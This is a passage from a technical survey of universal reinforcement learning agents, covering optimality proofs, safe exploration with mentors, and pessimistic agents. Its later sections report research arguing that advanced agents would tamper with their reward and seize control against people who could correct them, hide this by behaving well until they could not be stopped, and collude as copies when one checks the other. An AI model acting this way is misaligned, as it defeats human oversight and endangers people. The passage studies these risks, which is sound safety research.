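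For AIXI, this agreement covers only the actions AIXI takes. A Thompson sampler has a real chance of following the optimal policy of any environment that keeps its weight. Even if the period in question includes a new draw, the agent picks the same environment twice in a row with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. Any disagreement about the results of that environment's optimal policy would therefore show up, at no less than $w_{\min}^2$ of its size, in the predictions about the agent's own future. Since the latter disagreement vanishes, so does the former. For a typical draw $\rho$ this gives

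$$V_\mu^*=V_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}\approx V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*}\le V_\rho^{\pi_\rho^*}\approx V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*}.$$

The policy that is optimal for the drawn environment is therefore almost optimal for the true one. The probability of an untypical draw goes to zero, and no gap exceeds 1, so the expected gap also goes to zero.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal because it commits to each sampled environment for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues describe an environment where checking for a possible treasure takes two moves without reward. If there is no treasure, the agent should turn back after the first move, but an agent that has sampled an environment with treasure keeps going. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below optimal, and this happens infinitely often. The 2016 paper left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter,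 in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal, but the 2016 proof does not establish this.

### From a vanishing gap to low regret

Regret is a stricter measure, because it compares the agent with a policy that knew the environment from the first step:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big].$$

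A single trap can make regret grow in proportion to $m$. Leike and colleagues exclude this with a recoverability assumption:

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})]\Big|\to0 .$$

Recoverability means that an agent that has behaved as badly as possible until step $t$ and then switches to the optimal policy loses almost nothing compared with one that has always behaved optimally. Asymptotic optimality in mean only makes the agent almost as good as the best policy from its own history. Recoverability also makes that history almost as good a starting point as any other. If the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, then regret per step goes to zero for any agent that is optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling.

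Recoverability is hard to satisfy under geometric discounting. Suppose an agent in the wrong room needs one step without reward to return to a room that gives reward 1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, being in the wrong room lowers the agent's normalized value by 0.1 at every time step. This loss never shrinks, so even this harmless environment is not recoverable. A slowly growing horizon solves the problem. For example, the discount weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ give a 5% horizon of about 600 steps at time step 10,000 and about 6,000 at time step one million. Under such discounting, every environment with finitely many hidden states is recoverable if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

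### Exploring for information

BayesExp, from Lattimore's 2013 thesis, and Inq, from Cohen and colleagues, explore when they expect to learn something. They measure learning by information gain, the distance between the posterior before and after new percepts $h'$:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu\mid hh')\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)} .$$

An observation that rules out one of two equally likely environments yields one bit of information. If the prior has finite entropy, the total expected information gain over the agent's life is finite, so exploration that yields information must diminish over time.

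BayesExp calculates the most information it can expect to gain within one effective horizon. If this amount exceeds a threshold that falls over time, it spends that horizon only on learning. Otherwise it acts like a Bayesian agent. BayesExp explores its environment more thoroughly than Thompson sampling, which tries only policies that are optimal for some candidate environment. But it makes no random choices, so it cannot be strongly optimal, by the 2011 theorem.

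Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, avoids long commitments. It considers the most informative plan of every length $m$, including plans that began up to $m-1$ steps ago. At each step it takes the next action of a given plan with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac1{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the plan's expected information gain and $\eta$ is a constant. With the remaining probability it takes the Bayes-optimal action. To carry out a three-step plan deliberately, Inq has to choose it three times in a row, each time with probability at most 1/36. That happens at most about once in 47,000 attempts, but the agent can turn back after any step.

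The proof that Inq is strongly optimal relies on the finite supply of information. Inq's probability of following an exploratory plan is tied to the information it expects to gain from that plan. If the probability stayed above a fixed level, Inq would complete the plan again and again and gain unlimited information. So the probability must go to zero for every plan, and the expected gain must too. Inq can then predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps, which is enough for planning because its horizon is bounded. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent whose horizon grows without bound can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they have no proof.

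Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling on grids, using a test bed that Aslanides and colleagues built. An agent sees only which neighbouring cells are walls, and one cell gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 on each visit. The results are averages over 50 runs per agent, with a discount factor of 0.99 and 600 simulated futures for each decision. All three agents did about equally well on the grid of 100 cells. On the grid of 400, Inq matched BayesExp and outperformed Thompson sampling.

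The likely reason is the planner's six-step horizon. When the Thompson sampler drew a hypothesis that placed the reward further away, it could not plan a route and moved at random. The other two could always find something new to learn nearby. At a discount factor of 0.99, six steps account for only about 6% of the total weight, whereas the proofs require a full effective horizon. The experiment supports information-seeking as a practical heuristic, but it hardly tests the difference between strong optimality and the weaker forms.

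### Optimism in small classes

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, obtained stronger results by restricting the class of environments. Their agent for deterministic environments considers all candidates that fit the history and picks the one in which it could earn the most reward. It follows the optimal policy for that candidate until an observation contradicts the candidate. If none ever does, the agent earns the reward the candidate predicted, which is at least as much as any policy could earn in the true environment.

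In a finite class, contradictions can occur only finitely often, so the agent acts exactly optimally from some step on. The number of mistakes it makes is also bounded. With 100 candidates, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 5% of the maximum value, the agent falls short by more than the tolerance on fewer than 3,000 steps in total.

In a random environment, the history rarely rules out a hypothesis completely. The agent therefore discards a candidate once the probability it assigned to the history falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability any candidate assigned. With 100 candidates and $z=0.0001$, the chance of discarding the true environment is below 1%, and if it is kept, the gap goes to zero. Sunehag and Hutter extended the result, with a suitable margin of error around the surviving candidates, to compact classes, which finitely many environments can approximate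 to any accuracy, such as the class of all MDPs with a given number of states. The class of all computable environments is too large for either theorem.

### An agent without a model of its environment

The agents described so far all learn a model of their environment. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee of KAIST define AIQI, the first agent without such a model to be proved asymptotically optimal in general environments. AIQI predicts the return of each action it could take now, meaning the discounted reward it would collect over the next $H$ steps. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a fixed probability $\tau$ it acts at random.

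AIQI knows the return from an action only $H$ steps afterwards, so it records a completed return only once every $N$ steps, where $N \ge H$. It keeps $N$ predictors, one for each position in the $N$-step cycle, and rounds returns down to one of $M$ levels. The predictors need a grain of truth about the returns that AIQI's own behaviour produces, and reflective oracles can provide it.

For a discount factor $\gamma$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the theorem requires

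$$\tau\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad M\ge\frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\qquad \gamma^H\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad N\ge H+\log_\gamma\frac{\varepsilon}{5}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, AIQI may explore on at most one step in a thousand and needs at least 1,000 return levels. The horizon must be at least 66, since $0.9^{66}\approx0.00096$ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.001. The period must then be at least $66+37.1$, which rounds up to 104. With these values, random actions, rounding, rewards beyond the horizon, the proof's limited look-ahead and the remaining prediction error each account for at most 0.02 of the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

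AIQI learns an action's value on the assumption that the agent goes on behaving as it does now. The proof has to relate this to the action's optimal value, which may be much higher. If the agent's choice is nearly the best one given its own later behaviour, both now and at every step it could soon reach, the shortfalls from optimal value add up to a small total. Its predictions must therefore be accurate even along action sequences it would hardly ever choose.

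A fixed exploration rate ensures this. With two actions and $\tau=0.001$, AIQI takes any given action with probability at least 0.0005, so it tries any particular sequence of three with probability at least $1.25\times10^{-10}$, and this chance never declines. When the prediction error along the agent's own path goes to zero, the error along the rare sequence does too. If the agent instead explores with probability $1/t$, the chance of the sequence shrinks like $1/(8t^3)$. In the up-and-down environment above, an agent that otherwise goes up has less than one chance in ten million of ever going down three times in a row after step 1,000. With a fixed rate, however, the gap never closes completely, so AIQI's guarantee includes a tolerance.

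AIQI also needs data it gathered itself. If it learns from another policy's records, it estimates how well actions turn out when that policy chooses what to do next. It may then reject the first move of an excellent plan because the other policy seldom completed the plan. AIXI can instead learn a model from the same records and use it to plan its own later actions.

Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs each. Both programs used context tree weighting. For the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward on all three tasks, mainly because it does no search before it acts. However, the comparison favours a fast agent. The AIXI program ran for only 10,000 steps, fewer than Veness and colleagues had given it on any of these tasks. The experiments also did not meet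 the theorem's conditions. The period equalled the horizon, which was 2 to 12 steps. Returns had 9 or 13 levels, and exploration declined from 99.9% to a floor of 1%.

The same method of proof repaired an earlier result. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues defined Self-AIXI, which learns a model of its environment and another of its own behaviour. It chooses the action with the highest value, assuming it will keep behaving as predicted. Their optimality proof assumed in effect that the agent's estimates are also sound for actions it does not take. Cole Wyeth objected in 2025 that nothing justified this assumption. Kim and Lee added exploration at a fixed rate and proved the modified agent optimal up to a tolerance, provided that its models have a grain of truth. The original Self-AIXI, which does not explore, still lacks such a proof.

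### Speed and cost

Apart from the bound for finite deterministic classes, none of these theorems gives a rate of convergence. Leike and colleagues think that rates are probably impossible for classes as large as theirs. The lock with a million codes shows why, since an agent may have to try nearly all of them, and a larger class contains locks of every size. In the worked example with two actions, the proof for AIQI guarantees the tolerance of 0.1 only once the prediction error falls below roughly $10^{-129}$, though the agent may do well much sooner.

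Discounting makes this omission more serious. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first hundred steps carry 99.997% of the total weight when the agent starts. Asymptotic optimality allows any behaviour during those steps, and during any later finite period.

Learning can also lose an agent more reward than it gains, as judged by the agent's own prior. Leike and colleagues consider a set of slot machines in which one is known to pay slightly less than 1 every time, an unidentified one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If the known machine pays 0.99 and there are 1,000 others, a Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stays with the known one and gives up 0.01 per step. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 worthless machines, on average, before it finds the best. The loss can be far greater when actions are irreversible, because any of them might lead to a large reward and an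 asymptotically optimal agent has to try them, even at the risk of its own destruction.

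## What the framework has shown about AI safety

Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the world, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, make every event either happen or become inaccessible. These events include the agent's own destruction, which is therefore more than a remote risk.

### Why the agent has to try everything

The No Heaven assumption is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, so the agent's value eventually stays below some level short of 1. An event is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed $k$-step plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. A plan can be any computable deterministic policy, and a situation is recognizable if a program can identify it from the history.

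Suppose the right situation for a one-step plan kept recurring, but the agent carried out the plan only $n$ times. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent carries out the plan once more, and then gives reward 1 forever. This environment is computable, and the agent's history is equally probable in both. Whenever the situation recurs, carrying out the plan again would be worth 1 in the imagined environment, while the value of the agent's policy stays clearly below 1. This gap never closes, which contradicts strong optimality. The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often, and induction on the number of steps extends this to longer plans.

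If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $N$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. At 1% per attempt, the chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1%. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether a jump from a great enough height would let him fly. He never tried it and accepted that he might be missing something wonderful, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to settle such questions.

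Weakly optimal agents do little better, since either the event happens or the share of time in which it is accessible falls to zero. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even in worlds that violate No Heaven. AIQI does too, because it keeps taking random actions at a fixed rate.

Cohen and colleagues leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem covers any event. They describe an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction as incapacitated, because in the real world that would mean losing many ordinary abilities. They note that staff in psychiatric hospitals know even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-harm. Under the broader formal definition, an event also becomes inaccessible if the best available chance of causing it shrinks to zero, as might happen in a world that people keep making safer. The theorem therefore does not imply ruin in every case, and it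 gives no time by which ruin must occur. It does show that an agent with this guarantee cannot survive forever if the danger stays fixed.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, normally maximizes value in its Bayesian mixture, as AIXI does. When it explores, it lets the mentor choose the action. Mentee has a prior over the mentor's possible policies as well as over environments, and it calculates how much it expects to learn from a period under the mentor's control. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer.

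The guarantee requires that both priors have finite entropy and include the truth, and that the effective horizon is bounded. Then, with probability one, the chance that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually falls short of the mentor's by no more than any chosen margin. The proof again uses the fact that there is only a finite amount of information to gain. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict how well the mentor's policy would do. If its own plan were clearly worse, it would notice and change the plan.

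They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells that contained walls, sources of reward and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee, since only its mentor knew where the traps were. Still, it showed that an agent can outperform an unskilled mentor while relying on the mentor's knowledge of danger.

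Mentee's mentor has to be available when the agent asks and must not stumble into the disaster in question while exploring, but it need not be an expert at the task. Giving the mentor a veto over the agent's actions would demand more of it. A person may never carry out a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, yet fail to recognize the danger when an agent begins it. However, Mentee's safety guarantee covers only exploration, so a mistaken generalization can still destroy the agent when it follows its own plan.

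### Avoiding what has never happened

To protect the agent's own plans as well, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst case. It takes the environments with the highest posterior weights until together they carry more than a share $\beta$ of the total. From this set $\mathcal M_t^\beta$ it derives its policy:

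$$\pi_t^\beta\in\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples one environment and one mentor policy from its posteriors and calculates that policy's value in that environment. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, the agent ends up performing at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

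The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened. Let $\mu_E$ be an environment identical to the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until then, both environments assign the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the weight of $\mu_E$ remains a fixed multiple $c_E$ of the weight of $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays in the set, and any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

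$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

The dogmatic prior described earlier uses the same kind of threat to keep an agent on a foolish policy. Here the threat keeps the agent away from unprecedented events, and designers do not need to define the events they fear.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If the true environment has a prior weight of 1% and $\mu_E$ has a thousandth of that, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=0.9999999$. A long initial period under the mentor's control would help by raising the true environment's weight before the agent takes over. The theorem also requires that the class of candidates contains the true environment, that a program within the class's computing limits can detect $E$, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum.

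The mentor must be trusted not to cause $E$ when $E$ is a disaster, because the theorem does not rule this out, and once $E$ has happened, the agent may cause it again. The theorem applies to welcome events as well as disasters, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to do something new and good.

But the agent does more than imitate its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

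### When the agent controls its own reward

Safe exploration protects against accidents, but an agent that has learned its environment well can still be dangerous because it pursues reward successfully. Suppose a supervisor enters a score into a computer, and the agent receives that score as its reward. The agent could hypothesize that reward follows the supervisor's satisfaction (the intended hypothesis) or that it follows the number in the computer (the literal hypothesis). The two hypotheses agree as long as the supervisor enters honest scores. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can refute the literal hypothesis, because the agent observes only the reward itself.

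In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends the six premises behind their conclusion:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does, including hypotheses about the source of its reward.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start with a large bias against the literal hypothesis.
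4. An experiment that tells the two hypotheses apart costs little under either of them.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in a game it is possible to win.

An agent that values future reward highly may test the literal hypothesis even if it gives that hypothesis little weight. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step under both hypotheses, while changing the number earns 1 per step under the literal hypothesis and nothing under the intended one. The agent can change the number for one step and return to work if that earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the test is worthwhile if the literal hypothesis has a weight above about 1.5%. With a discount factor of 0.5, the threshold rises to about 43%, because one lost step matters more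 to a short-sighted agent.

If the test succeeds, the agent has a reason to secure its reward permanently. People who might correct the number threaten that reward, and more resources can always make the agent's control of it slightly more secure. The conclusion, as an article in The Decoder puts it, is that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. The step from tampering to catastrophe depends on premises 5 and 6, which are general judgements about capability, not theorems about AIXI.

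Each premise can fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards may be strongly biased against hypotheses about the computer running the game. Short-sighted planning weakens premise 4, as the calculation shows. The pessimistic agent avoids premise 2 because it does not weigh the benefits of learning in the ordinary way. Physically confining both the agent and its operator during a task could block premise 5. Cohen doubts that developers will adopt such measures unless they are trying to prevent this particular failure.

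Redesigning the reward program does not resolve the problem either. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Tom Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, analyses agents that may tamper with the program that computes their reward. One remedy is for the agent to judge future outcomes by its current reward program, so that it gains nothing from changing the program. Cohen objects that such an agent could still feed the program false input, and that the proposed fix for this requires a model of the world that nobody can supply.

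The main objection to the argument is that reward shapes an agent during training but need not become the trained agent's goal. For example, many people choose not to take certain drugs even though they know the drugs would feel intensely rewarding. Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what produces points and then do it. Critics answer that the agent could pursue points as a means to some other goal, which it would still have after the game ended.

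The objection does not apply to AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition, but it does raise doubt about whether conclusions about AIXI carry over to trained neural networks. Even if they do, tampering may not appear early. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an agent planning to tamper would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it.

### Goals other than reward

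Cole Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to goals that a designer could specify directly, partly because a reward maximizer might seek power. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to every possible history, so the percepts no longer need to include a reward.

An optimal policy exists if $u$ is continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change $u$ only by an arbitrarily small amount. Without this condition, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

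The agent still has an incentive to tamper under this extension, because $u$ depends on what the agent perceives. An agent whose utility counts the diamonds it sees could gain as much from a false camera image as from real diamonds.

It also raises a question about semimeasures, the hypotheses that may stop producing percepts. The agent needs to know what utility to assign to the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the problem with an environment in which a safe action always pays 1. A risky action pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the payment arrives. The weight of step $t$ is $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes the risky action reaches its $t$-th payment with probability $2^{-t}$, so the policy is worth

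$$2\Big(\frac14+\frac1{16}+\frac1{64}+\ldots\Big)=\frac23 ,$$

while always taking the safe action is worth 1.

This calculation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives nothing. But a hypothesis may stop making predictions without implying death. The missing probability can instead be read as complete ignorance about what comes next, in which case it could belong to any continuation of the history. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate this case with the Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation.

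In the example, every possible reward is either 1 or 2, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. The risky policy is then worth $1+\frac14+\frac1{16}+\ldots=\frac43$. An agent prefers the safe action if it treats missing probability as death, but the risky one if it treats missing probability as ignorance.

The two readings agree whenever 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, which is the usual setting for AIXI. Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter found in 2016 that agents with negative rewards can be suicidal, because death ends the losses. A cautious agent that treats missing probability as ignorance instead expects the losses to continue.

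Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. One technical advantage of the ignorance reading is that a program can approximate the resulting values from below for a wide range of utility functions.

### An agent inside its world

Whatever its goal, AIXI assumes that it is separate from its environment, so that nothing there can change its policy. Wyeth and Hutter repeat the common comparison to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game.

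The most direct remedy is joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Ordinary AIXI changes the weights of its hypotheses only in response to percepts, while joint AIXI also gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted its action. The agent therefore treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

This can interfere with learning even in a trivial environment. Wyeth and Hutter consider one that returns each action as the next percept, so that 0 produces 0 and 1 produces 1. They show that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never learns this rule. Again and again, it gives the correct percept a probability at least a fixed amount below 1. Ordinary AIXI's mixture does learn the rule, whatever the actions, because the copying environment starts with positive weight and predicts every percept correctly.

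The harmful sequence is incomputable, and an adversary has to choose it. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's own actions come from a process outside its hypotheses, so nothing guarantees that the actions will be easy to learn from. Whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself is unknown. If the agent instead removes the missing probability by rescaling its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions. Nobody has established whether this extends to random environments.

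*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, gives a more constructive answer. Their embedded Bayesian agents form beliefs about entire universes, including the agents themselves. Reflective oracles provide a class of universes rich enough to contain these agents, so the agents' prior contains a grain of truth, and their predictions of themselves and of one another converge to the truth.

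Such an agent can use what it knows about itself to predict others. The universal prior favors this because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation might give each player 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. If an agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice with probability $q$, cooperation is worth $0.6q$ and defection is worth $0.2q+(1-q)$. Cooperation is better when $q$ exceeds about 71%, as it does against an exact copy, where $q$ is 1.

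Classical game theory recommends defection even against a copy, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues instead study agents that follow evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what an agent would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. They prove that these agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. The result suggests a way for AI systems built from the same model to cooperate, but the same reasoning could help two copies collude when one is supposed to check the other.

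These agents model themselves as part of the world, but they still have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation of AIXI built on reflective oracles, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself.
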